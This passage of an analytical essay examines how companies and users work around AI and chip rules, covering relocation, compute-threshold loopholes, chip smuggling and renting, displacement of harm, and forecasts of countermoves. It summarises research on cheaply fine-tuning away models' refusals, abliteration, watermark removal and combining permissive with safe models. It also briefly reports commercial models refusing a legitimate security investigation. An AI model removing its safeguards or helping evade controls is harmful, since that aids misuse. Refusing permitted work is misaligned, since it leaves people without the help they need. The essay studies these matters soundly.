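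A company can take the more drastic step of moving to another country. The startup behind Manus, an AI agent, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025, after the US Treasury had asked about an American firm's investment in it. US investment rules were probably not the only reason, since Singapore also offered easier access to foreign customers. Companies sometimes only threaten to leave. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the planned AI Act, but two days later he said it had no plans to leave.

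Changing a company's owner on paper is easier than moving the company. In October 2023, the Commerce Department extended its chip controls to companies based in China, wherever they operated. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) cites *New York Times* reporting that the owner of Megaspeed, a new cloud company, transferred it to a newly created company in Singapore three weeks after the change, and that Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider four days after the transfer.

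Megaspeed had no customers at the time, and it ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash. After the Chinese company Alibaba promised to become its main customer, Megaspeed raised billions of dollars and spent them on AI chips. Suppliers shipped the chips without a licence because Megaspeed was officially Singaporean. The timing suggests that its owner was responding to the new rule, but investigators have not yet established whether Megaspeed was a front for a Chinese company.

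Other companies rely on gaps or exemptions in the rules. The US restricts sales to Inspur, a Chinese server maker, but its controls don't stop companies from selling AI chips to Chinese firms inside the United States. McGuire says suppliers can therefore sell to Aivres, Inspur's American affiliate, without a licence. Aivres was one of Megaspeed's main suppliers. In June 2025 Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list, but Megaspeed kept getting chips from other Nvidia customers, possibly including Aivres.

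### Changing the rule

Companies can also lobby to get a rule weakened or repealed. This is lawful, and governments often invite it. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with different terms for different groups of countries. In formal comments that April, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2025) called the approach "poorly calibrated" and said that it covered consumer products and older chips as well as the frontier systems the government was worried about.

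The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It formally rescinded most of the rule in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The industry got much of what it wanted, but not only because of its lobbying. Foreign governments had also protested, and a new president had taken office.

Dropping the rule also left lawyers unsure whether an older one, the 2023 licence requirement, still covered Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. The Commerce Department said on May 31, 2026 that it did (*BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements*, 2026). Quartz (2026) reported that the issue was whether Chinese AI companies with operations in countries such as Malaysia had been able to get high-end chips.

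American companies have also lobbied over state AI laws. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many of these laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

Supporters of a single federal standard argue that a company can't reasonably follow 50 sets of rules. They say small firms would suffer most and the burden could help China catch up. Opponents reply that Congress has passed no comparable safety law, so overriding state laws would remove binding duties without replacing them. State officials from both parties have taken this side, and many also want to stay free to act before Congress does.

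AI companies have funded both campaigns. Investors and an OpenAI co-founder backed a political group that favours a federal standard and opposes many state rules, while Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI regulation. The choice between state and federal rules is a version of Lancieri's trade-off within one country. A national law would end the differences between states, but a weak one would lower protection in states such as California that already have stricter rules.

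### Compute thresholds

Some laws apply only to AI models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. Regulators use this compute threshold because models trained with more computation tend to be more capable, and because developers can estimate the amount before training a model. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (single additions or multiplications). Its developer must then test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, track serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

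A standard estimate of training computation is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training words

For each word (strictly, each token), the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 300 billion parameters and 5 trillion training words therefore uses:

6 × (3 × 10¹¹) × (5 × 10¹²) = 9 × 10²⁴ operations

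This is 10% below the EU's threshold. Training on another 600 billion words would take the model just over it.

A developer could also stop at 9 × 10²⁴ and improve the model in some other way. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate how much computation four kinds of technique might save. Applied to this example, their estimates give the following results:

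| Technique | What the developer does | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains the finished model further on selected material | Performance rises by about 2% once the extra training reaches 14.4% of the original computation |
| Distillation and other reuse | Uses an existing model to help train the new one | Similar ability to a model trained from scratch with up to 9 × 10²⁵ operations |
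| Model expansion | Adds parameters to a trained model and continues training | Similar ability to a model trained from scratch with 1.1–3.8 × 10²⁵ operations |
| More computation at the time of use | Lets the model work longer on each answer or try many solutions | Similar ability to a model trained with about 9 × 10²⁶ operations, if each answer takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation |

These numbers are rough because Pistillo and Villalobos took them from experiments not designed to measure such savings, and the results may not hold for every task or for models of this size. Spending 1,000 times as much on each answer is affordable for a few difficult problems but not for a chatbot with millions of users.

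EU rules already address part of this. The AI Act counts all the computation used for training, including fine-tuning. If the developer in the example used another 14.4% for fine-tuning, the total would be about 1.03 × 10²⁵ and the model would exceed the threshold. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines also count computation used to generate synthetic training data, which covers some of the computation used in distillation. Pistillo and Villalobos had recommended a stronger correction, which allowed for developers cutting their computation by up to about a factor of ten when they reuse another model.

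Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties, as a rule of thumb, only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. For the example model, that would be 3 × 10²⁴ operations. This spares small firms that make minor changes, but it also creates another threshold that a company can stay under.

Computation at the time of use doesn't count towards the training total, but the Commission can still classify a model as a systemic risk on other evidence, such as its performance on benchmarks. In *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, Harned describes a possible distillation scheme in which a company trains a large model that it never offers in the EU, uses it to teach a smaller one, and sells only the smaller one there. Harned thinks this might fail because regulators could judge the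 smaller model by what it can do.

Pistillo and Villalobos illustrate these loopholes with hypothetical developers, and Harned describes what a company "might" do. Neither identifies a company that kept a model under the threshold to avoid the law. By the end of 2024, about 20 models seemed to have crossed the EU's threshold. Many developers evidently thought a more capable model was worth the extra duties. Harned quotes an estimate that 10²⁵ operations cost only $7–10 million, so a leading developer that stayed below the threshold would give up most of the advantage of its much larger budget.

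Developers of smaller models have more reason to aim just below the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, but this is hard to detect. A developer that trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ operations may have stopped there to avoid the law, or because it ran out of money. An unusual cluster of models just below the threshold, or internal documents explaining the choice, would be better evidence.

### Rules that companies can't easily leave

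Moving headquarters doesn't exempt a company from a rule that applies to everyone who sells in a market. The EU's AI Act covers models placed on the EU market, wherever their developers are based. A Californian company that moved to Singapore would still have to comply to sell its models in Germany. Otherwise, it would have to give up European customers, as Meta did for some of its models.

A company may also follow one rule everywhere, as Anthropic did with Claude's watermark, because that is easier than maintaining separate versions. This is most likely when the measure is cheap or the company can't reliably tell where people will use the product. When a rule affects a valuable feature, the company has a stronger reason to build a separate version or withhold the product.

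The largest American developers probably couldn't leave the United States, according to Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*. Moving controlled chips out of the country counts as an export, so the president could block it. The president could also use emergency economic powers to freeze money and stop foreign transactions without approval from Congress. A company that abandoned its American assets would still need chips from manufacturers that depend on US technology, and most major international banks would avoid it for fear of losing access to the US.

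Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, concludes that companies can't credibly threaten to leave the US to prevent regulation. The legal powers it describes are broad, and the order that made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 showed that the government would use export controls against a leading developer at short notice. But the argument applies only to a handful of companies that need enormous numbers of chips, not to a small startup like the one behind Manus or a developer that stays in the US and lobbies.

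Redwood Research also argues that a departing company couldn't smuggle its chips out, because it would need to move millions and smugglers often move only a few thousand at a time. The argument still holds for a whole company's chips, but recent allegations involve smuggling far more than a few thousand.

### Smuggled chips

Of all AI rules, chip controls have the best evidence of evasion, which includes criminal cases, trade records and interviews with sellers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to a Senate committee on December 3, 2026, that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. He also said that Nvidia had complied with the controls (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). McGuire complains that Huang wouldn't say how many chips had gone to Megaspeed.

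Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI's growth, estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025. That would be about a third of China's AI computing power. The 90% range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The estimate combines two methods. In the first, the researchers added up alleged diversions from legitimate supply chains, lowered the total to allow for false or exaggerated claims, and raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. This gave a median of about 530,000. In the second, they multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each might sell, then added an allowance for chips that bypassed those sellers. This gave about 700,000.

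The biggest uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. In its central estimate, Epoch AI assumes that reporters and investigators find about a quarter of it, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its plausible range is 10% to 80%, and the same known cases imply eight times as much smuggling if the rate is 10% than if it is 80%.

The known cases are also concentrated. The alleged diversions add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for almost nine-tenths of them:

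- Supermicro is an American server maker. The Justice Department charged several of its employees with diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia-based servers through a front company. Prosecutors specifically allege that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025, and they imply that most of the rest did too.
- Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, according to Bloomberg, but Nvidia's own count found only about 86,000 across its sites. Epoch AI treats the missing 50,000 as a possible diversion. They could also be somewhere else outside China, so its model allows for the possibility that none reached China.

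Courts have not yet tested most of these allegations. In one case that ended in a plea deal, involving a company called Hao Global, 1,776 chips were believed to have reached China, less than 1% of the alleged total.

Other estimates are similar, though they are not fully independent. CNAS (2025) put the 2024 total at about 140,000 chips, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk used the CNAS figure to project about 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI used parts of the CNAS method for its estimate of resales. An error in CNAS's assumptions about sellers could therefore affect all three estimates.

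Trade records also fit the allegations about companies in Southeast Asia. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, but it doesn't prove smuggling, because countries sometimes classify the same goods differently.

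Smugglers have a strong incentive because chips can resell in China for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, and Chinese law doesn't forbid the sale. The *Financial Times* found that over $1 billion worth of smuggled AI chips entered China in the about three months after the US restricted the H20 in 2025.

Governments can reduce the incentive to smuggle chips by allowing more legal sales. In January 2026 the US began to consider licences case by case for chips in the class of the H200, a more powerful successor to the H100. The rule, published in the Federal Register, caps shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the amount shipped to American customers. Chinese buyers must also prevent unauthorised people from using the chips remotely. If legal H200s replace smuggled chips, the authorities know who bought them, but China may end up with more computing power in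 total.

Congress may limit further loosening of chip controls. Senators added the AI OVERWATCH Act to their annual defence bill in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). The act would restrict sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China. McGuire expects it to pass by the end of 2026 and says the restrictions would last at least 18 months.

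### Rented chips

A Chinese company can train a model on chips it doesn't own by renting computing power from a data centre in Malaysia, for example, and sending its data and instructions over the internet. Until November 2026, US export rules generally allowed this because they controlled where chips went and who bought them, not who used them remotely. Renting was therefore arbitrage, not smuggling, and Epoch AI leaves it out of its estimate.

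A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would authorise the Commerce Department to regulate foreigners' remote use of controlled chips. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *HR 2683 Passes in House* (2026). It then went to the Senate Banking Committee, where PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood* still listed it in August.

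In June two House members proposed a milder measure, the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) quotes one sponsor, Josh Gottheimer, as saying that China should not be able to avoid the controls by "simply renting what they can't buy".

The Commerce Department acted before Congress did. Since November 19, 2026, it has required exporters to get a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies based in China. The requirement also applies if the data centre takes on such customers later. Data centres that already served them have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

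The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 H100s. This measure combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. The rule adds together data centres that share work as a single system, to prevent companies from dividing a large order among several sites.

Companies might still divide their business so that it falls outside the rule. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider whether to separate the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest. Separating it could be ordinary compliance, since it makes a customer's use easier to measure. But data centres that were truly separate might each stay below the limit. The rule is too new for there to be evidence that anyone has tried this.

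The rule also requires licences for chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American companies. A company could therefore no longer receive controlled chips without a licence just by having a new address in Singapore, as Megaspeed did. Legitimate buyers in those countries now face extra paperwork or delays because of what others did there.

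Tighter rules on renting chips could also push some renters to buy smuggled ones, which would leave the US with less influence over those renters. A data centre can cut off a suspicious customer, and the US can put pressure on the data centre's operator, but neither can switch off a smuggled chip inside China.

### Whether the controls sped up Chinese chips

Chinese companies can also buy chips made by Huawei and other domestic manufacturers. Critics say US controls helped create this alternative by guaranteeing Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said they had given Chinese companies the motivation and government support to develop faster. Nvidia has a financial interest in this argument because it loses sales under the controls.

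Chinese developers that can't rely on American supplies plausibly have a good reason to help Huawei improve, even if its chips are worse at first. But China made chip self-sufficiency a national goal years before the 2022 controls. It also restricted H20 imports after the US allowed them again, which suggests that it would have supported domestic chipmakers even under looser US rules, though fear of future controls may have influenced that decision.

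Faster progress by Huawei doesn't necessarily mean that China has more computing power than it would have had without the controls. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reported that Huawei was aiming to produce 400,000 Ascend 910 chips in 2025. Epoch AI thought this was too few for frontier training, because many AI companies would share them and the chips had a high defect rate. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent were still placing large orders for Nvidia chips.

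The premium for smuggled chips supports the same conclusion. Buyers would be unlikely to pay up to double for an illegally exported Nvidia chip if they could easily get a domestic one that worked as well. But most of this evidence comes from 2025, and the gap may narrow as Chinese factories expand.

American lawmakers are also trying to slow that expansion. The MATCH Act, which McGuire also expects to pass by the end of 2026, would tighten controls on chipmaking machines. It would ban exports to China of all the Dutch company ASML's deep ultraviolet immersion lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. Chip factories can't replace these machines as easily as a data centre can replace its chips, though a ban would give China another reason to develop its own.

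## How much protection remains after people adapt

Whether a safeguard works depends on how much harm remains compared with how much there would have been without it. Evidence that people evade it, even on a large scale, doesn't settle that question. Despite the smuggling, for example, chip controls may have left China with far fewer AI chips than it would otherwise have bought.

### Adding up the remaining harm

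The harm that remains after people adapt has three parts:

remaining harm = harm that still gets through + displaced harm + harm that the countermoves create

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people would do 1,000 units of harm with a model that had no safeguards. A safeguard blocks 800 units and 200 get through. Half of the blocked users give up. The other half, who would have done 400 units of harm, switch to a tool that is 40% as effective and do 160. New bypass tools add 50. The total is 410 units, so the safeguard cuts harm by 59%, not by the 80% it blocked.

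The result depends heavily on what the blocked users do next:

| What the blocked users do (invented numbers) | Gets through | Displaced | Created | Total | Change in harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All give up, and nobody makes bypass tools | 200 | 0 | 0 | 200 | −80% |
| Half switch to a tool 40% as effective | 200 | 160 | 50 | 410 | −59% |
| Half switch to an equally effective tool | 200 | 400 | 50 | 650 | −35% |
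| All switch to an equally effective tool | 200 | 800 | 50 | 1,050 | +5% |

A safeguard makes things worse if displaced and created harm together exceed the 800 units it blocked. If half the users switch to an equally effective tool, the countermoves would have to create more than 400 units of new harm. If they all switch, any new harm is enough. A safeguard can also make things worse without any created harm if people switch to something more dangerous than what they lost.

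Harm created by a workaround is easy to overlook because it often involves people the safeguard never blocked. When thieves steal API keys to supply relay services, the keys' owners pay for the usage even if the relays' customers do nothing harmful with it. A tool like DECCP, built to remove Chinese censorship from AI models, can also create harm when it removes a model's other refusals.

The example also assumes that every blocked user would have done the same amount of harm, but the people who give up are probably the least committed. If they make up half of the users but would have done only a tenth of the blocked harm, the others do 288 units of harm with the weaker tool. The total is then 538, a cut of 46%.

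Safeguards also burden honest users, which none of the above takes into account. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), which is about AI in academic publishing, warns that sophisticated participants may adapt to a control while its false positives continue to harm ordinary users. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, describes a case from July 2026, when Hugging Face was investigating a break-in to its own systems. Commercial models refused to analyse the records because they contained real attack code, so the investigators finished the job with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own computers. In this case, working around a safeguard helped to limit harm.

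### Crime that moves and benefits that spread

Criminologists have studied displacement for decades, mostly by checking whether crime rises near places where police or owners have made it harder to commit. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of such measures. In 26% of the checks they found signs that crime had moved, and in 27% they found signs that the benefits had spread. Benefits spread when crime also falls in places the measure didn't cover, for instance because burglars don't know exactly which houses have new locks. When crime did move, the increase was on average smaller than the reduction.

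These percentages are a rough guide. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* explains that the 102 evaluations contained 574 checks, and that many of the studies were too weakly designed to support confident conclusions. The checks focused mainly on crime moving to another place, which they found 23% of the time. Only 5% of checks looked for crime moving to another time, but 36% of those found it. Another 14% looked for moves to another type of target, and 33% of those found them. Someone who switches chatbots is changing tools, which is more like a burglar changing methods than moving to the next street, and researchers have rarely studied changes of method well.

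Later reviews mostly agree with Guerette and Bowers. *Displacement of Crime and Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits* examined 43 studies of larger areas and found that displacement was uncommon there too.

A large experiment in Bogotá was less encouraging. In 2016 the city randomly assigned 1,919 streets to different treatments, including eight months of doubled police patrols. *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2021) reports that most crime seemed to move to neighbouring streets. In a 2019 version of the paper, Blattman and colleagues could rule out a fall in total crime of more than 2–3%. Property crime moved most easily, but there were signs that murders and rapes fell by 5% across the city. One interpretation they offer is that people with a sustained motive go elsewhere, whereas preventing a crime of passion may stop it for good.

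If that also holds for AI, fraud and commercial distillation should readily move elsewhere, because the people behind them have a lasting financial motive. A teenager who makes a sexual deepfake of a classmate on impulse is more likely to give up if the first app refuses.

Sometimes a safeguard shifts nearly all the harm elsewhere. In 2010 a version of the painkiller OxyContin that was harder to abuse came out. Evans, Lieber and Power (2019), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, found that heroin deaths began to climb the month after opioid consumption stopped rising, and that they grew faster where heroin had been easier to get. A heroin death replaced each opioid death prevented. *Revisiting the OxyContin Reformulation* shows that some users first switched to a similar prescription drug, Opana ER. When the manufacturer reformulated Opana ER 18 months later,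 more users moved to heroin.

The long-run effect may have been worse than a one-for-one exchange. In *The Evolving Consequences of Oxycontin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, Powell and Pacula find that deaths from fentanyl and from drugs such as cocaine later rose more in states where OxyContin abuse had been more common. They conclude that the reformulation made illegal drug markets grow. In the formula, those later deaths would count partly as created harm, since a market that expands to serve displaced customers can also attract new ones.

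### Drivers who take more risks

A safeguard might also change the behaviour of the people it protects. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers who feel safer drive less carefully, a response economists call risk compensation. In the interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman and Strong discuss the original finding that US safety rules introduced in 1966 had led to more accidents but less harmful ones, leaving the number of driver deaths unchanged.

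Other researchers soon disputed the result. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, rejected Peltzman's assumptions, model and data. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offsetting behaviour, but the devices' protective effect was much larger.

Studies of seat belt laws have found little sign that drivers take more risks when they wear belts. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) found that belts reduced deaths, though by less than the US government had estimated, and found no significant support for risk compensation. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) extended that work to 2019. It found that laws letting police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt were associated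 with 5–9% fewer deaths among people in vehicles. If belted drivers had become reckless, more pedestrians and cyclists should have died, but most of its estimates showed no such increase, though a few did.

The question isn't completely settled. *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* notes that most tests of car safety policies had found some offsetting, but they used aggregate figures, which can't show how individual drivers behaved. Peltzman now calls his 1975 study "a primitive piece of work" and says the remaining debate is about how large the response is in particular cases. The seat belt evidence suggests the response is usually much too small to cancel the benefit.

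With AI, developers are the people most likely to respond to a safeguard by taking more risk. Anthropic's broad biology filter, for example, let the company release Fable 5 without waiting for a more precise one. If a classifier makes a company confident enough to release a more dangerous model, it can reduce harm compared with releasing that model unprotected but increase harm compared with not releasing it. Anyone who says that a safeguard cut harm by 59% therefore has to say which comparison they mean.

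### What carries over to AI

The closest parallel with good data is a police operation against websites that sell DDoS attacks, which flood a target with traffic until it stops responding. In December 2022 the FBI seized the web addresses of the 48 largest services, about half of those operating. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) found that more than half of the sites came back, typically within a day, but with 80–90% fewer visitors. Attacks worldwide fell by 20–40% for about six weeks at most. A second round of seizures in May 2023 had little effect.

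Many customers evidently didn't follow their old service to its new address. Some probably found another seller, because attacks would have stayed down if they had all given up. Vu and colleagues also had records of the attacks, so they didn't have to judge the operation by the number of revived sites, which would have understated its effect, or by the number of visitors to those sites, which would have overstated it.

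Casual customers were easy to discourage for a while. Vu and colleagues cite an earlier British campaign that used search adverts to warn people that such attacks are illegal. The campaign cost a few thousand pounds and stopped the growth in attacks on UK targets for six months, but the effect disappeared soon after the adverts ended.

Effort and motive should matter in much the same way for AI. But a burglar who learns to defeat a new lock still has to break into each house, while one person who removes a model's refusals can give the modified model to everyone, so the share of blocked users who give up is likely to fall over time. Police can also repeat a crackdown, but nobody can recall a modified model that people have already downloaded.

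The benefits of AI safeguards may also spread less to unprotected systems than the benefits of burglary prevention spread to unprotected houses. A burglar who tries the wrong house risks arrest, so burglars who can't tell which houses are protected stay away from unprotected ones too. Someone whose request is refused by one chatbot can find out in seconds, usually at no risk, whether another will answer it.

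The open-weight models that people can use instead of closed ones are also improving. In AISI evaluations from July 2026, cited by Commey, the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models with similar cyber abilities. The lag was six to ten months in AISI's tests between January and September 2025. For any particular task, an open-weight model may therefore soon be as good as the closed model that refused. Attackers who need the best model available will still be behind as long as closed models keep improving. The largest open-weight models also remain difficult for individuals to run because of the hardware required. Kimi K3's developer recommends at least 64 specialised processors.

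### Two claims that safeguards backfire

Paz (2025) argues in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* that rules based on risk categories often displace or conceal harm instead of eliminating it. Paz imagines a regulator that imposes strict duties on high-risk hiring software. A company responds by splitting its system into a filter, a recommendation tool and a human review, none of which counts as high-risk. Each part passes its audit, but together they still discriminate. Small firms that can't afford to split their systems this way leave the market.

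This could happen, and auditing each part separately would miss it. But a rule *mainly* displaces harm only if more than half of the harm it blocks reappears. In the invented example, the figure is 20% with the weaker substitute and 50% with the equal one. Paz says the pattern recurs whenever such rules are applied to systems that adapt, but offers no measurements. Crime research suggests that displacement is usually partial. The AI cases in earlier sections are mixed. Deepfake activity rose on other sites after MrDeepfakes closed, but reporters found copies of only about a tenth of the models that Civitai deleted.

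Paz's claim can be tested, at least for hiring. Researchers could compare whom companies hired before and after the rule, regardless of what software they used or how they divided it up. If the final decisions became less discriminatory, the rule did more than shift discrimination from one place to another.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* claims more narrowly that restricting open-weight models may displace risk if people get no supervised alternative, such as subsidised access to a monitored cloud service. Two of its main pieces of evidence support this only weakly. It cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, which proves that people evade chip controls but not that the controls increased total risk. It also cites a Gartner survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using forbidden public AI tools. Most of those employees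 presumably wanted help with their work. The survey covers workplace bans, not limits on open-weight models, and doesn't measure harm.

The paper makes a better argument about fine-tuning. In one experiment it cites, researchers undid the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, with ten examples and for less than $0.20. Keeping a model's weights private therefore doesn't protect its safety training if customers can fine-tune it freely. But a provider can inspect customers' training data or close the service, which nobody can do for a downloaded copy.

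Commey models the conditions under which restriction would backfire. Commey assumes that each group excluded from an AI model finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate, λ per year. After t years, a share e^(−λt) of the group still has none, and these are the people who would gain from an open release.

| Group | Assumed λ | Share without a substitute after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 0.95 | 39% |
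| Defenders | 0.70 | 50% |
| Casual attackers | Near 0 | Almost 100% |

With these rates, restriction holds back a larger share of defenders than of sophisticated attackers, as the critics fear, but it also holds back nearly all casual attackers. If sophisticated attackers were slower (λ = 0.2) and defenders faster (λ = 1.5), restriction would hold back 82% of sophisticated attackers and 22% of defenders, so it would mostly hinder attackers.

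Commey also compared four release policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Keeping a model under the developer's control was best in 18.3% of them, and releasing it openly with removable safeguards was best in 43.6%. These percentages aren't probabilities, because the assumptions are illustrative rather than estimated from data. Control was best in 32.3% of combinations when Commey allowed a wider range of assumptions, and in 7.7% with a narrower range. In this analysis, the case for or against restriction depends on who finds substitutes first and how much casual misuse there is, so the results don't support a general conclusion against restriction.

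### What delay, cost and lost capability are worth

Even a safeguard that everyone eventually gets around can prevent harm in the meantime. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people would do 100 units of harm a month with a new model, and that an equally good substitute appears after six months. A safeguard that blocked all of this harm until the substitute appeared would cut the two-year total from 2,400 units to 1,800, or by 25%, even if every blocked user then switched.

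Delay helps more if defenders use it, for instance to fix the software flaws that the model can find, but they may not be quick enough. In one of Commey's examples, defenders get a model a year before its public release but take two years on average to put protection in place, while attackers find a substitute in three months on average. The defenders have about an 11% chance of being ready before the attackers find a substitute or the model becomes public.

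Cost offers less protection than one might expect, because an attacker who switches to an open-weight model may save money. Commey reports AISI's estimates for a long simulated cyberattack at advertised prices: about $85 with Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The attacker does lose time learning a new tool and, on difficult tasks, some capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* update also reports some evidence that getting around safeguards is becoming cheaper relative to building and maintaining them.

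The effort needed to remove a safeguard still helps deter casual misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says many users lack the skill or incentive to remove an open-weight model's safeguards, and describes highly motivated attackers as the greater concern. A safeguard that any expert can remove may therefore be worth having if the casual misuse it deters outweighs the legitimate work it obstructs. The availability of models with their safeguards already removed weakens this argument, because using one takes little skill.

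### What researchers would need to measure

No AI safeguard has good data for every part of the calculation.

| Quantity | What would measure it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Harm without the safeguard | Comparison of similar regions or services that get the safeguard at different times | Companies often launch a safeguard everywhere at once |
| Harm that gets through | Success rates in tests, combined with how often real users try | Testers are usually more skilled than ordinary users |
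| Share of blocked harm that moves | What people do before and after a refusal, across several providers | Providers can't see rivals' traffic or what people run at home |
| Effectiveness of the substitute | The same people trying the same tasks with the blocked model and the best alternative | Results date quickly as open-weight models improve |
| Harm the countermoves create | Thefts, frauds and misuse that depend on the market for bypasses | Some would have happened anyway |
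| Cost to honest users | Wrongly blocked requests, abandoned work and the time it takes to get an exception | Companies publish few of these figures |

Commey lists several of the same gaps, including how long sophisticated attackers need to find a substitute, how many attackers depend on easy public access, and how often providers block legitimate security work.

For common harms such as fraud and sexual deepfakes, researchers could follow Vu and colleagues in counting victims' reports, whichever tool the offender used. If several providers tightened their rules and reports then fell relative to places where they hadn't, that would be much better evidence than a fall in requests to one chatbot. Biological attacks are too rare to count this way, so estimates will have to rely on controlled tests of how far people get with harmless stand-in tasks, and on judgements about how many people would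 attempt a real attack.

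## Which countermoves can be foreseen

Forecasters have usually been right that people would work around a safeguard. They have been less accurate about what form the countermove would take, and least accurate about when it would come and how large it would be.

It can be easier to predict that someone shut out of an AI model will get a substitute than to predict how, partly because there are several possible routes, such as theft, distillation, a reseller or a competitor's release. In Commey's model, these routes are independent and the rates at which they open add together. If four routes each take two years to open on average, each has a rate of 0.5 a year and the combined rate is 2 a year. The average wait for the first route is then six months, and the chance of having a substitute within a year is 1 − e^(−2), or 86%. But each route has only a one-in-four chance of opening first, so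 the route is much harder to predict than the substitute.

Real routes are not fully independent. One crackdown can slow several of them at once, and then the wait is harder to predict too.

### Four predictions and how they turned out

The State of AI Report, an annual survey of the field, grades the forecasts it has made since 2018, 69 so far, on its *Predictions* page. It gives half credit for a "partial", for example when a forecast had the right event but the wrong size, or the right trend but the wrong actor. Several predictions about countermoves deserve a partial.

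Four are specific enough to score:

- In October 2023 Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, showed that fine-tuning could cheaply remove a model's refusals. They warned that nobody can recall released weights and that much more dangerous models might follow within a few years.
- A month later Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, published their proof that no watermark can survive every attacker, and expected its assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improved.
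- In June 2024 Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, predicted that attackers would gain more and more by using a strong, safe model together with a weak, permissive one.
- In February 2025 Pistillo and Villalobos listed ways to stay under compute thresholds.

| Prediction | Did it happen? | Was the form right? | Timing and size |
|---|---|---|---|
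| Cheap removal of refusals | Yes, but it had already begun | Partly | Roughly right about more dangerous models, with no forecast of how many people would use them |
| Watermark removal | Yes for text, less clearly for images | Yes | No date or amount given |
| Combining models | Yes in experiments, with less evidence from real attacks | Yes | The gain persisted with newer models |
| Avoiding compute thresholds | No known case | Unknown | No date or amount given |

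Lermen and colleagues needed only one graphics processor to train most of the refusals out of a model. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful questions, and their version refused five. But hobbyists had been publishing uncensored models since at least April 2023, so the paper did more to measure how little computing power an existing countermove needed than to predict a new one. It suggested that future work try other ways of training refusals out, but abliteration, which later became popular, needs no training. The paper's warning about capability looks sound, since an open-weight model could write some working browser exploits by September 2026.

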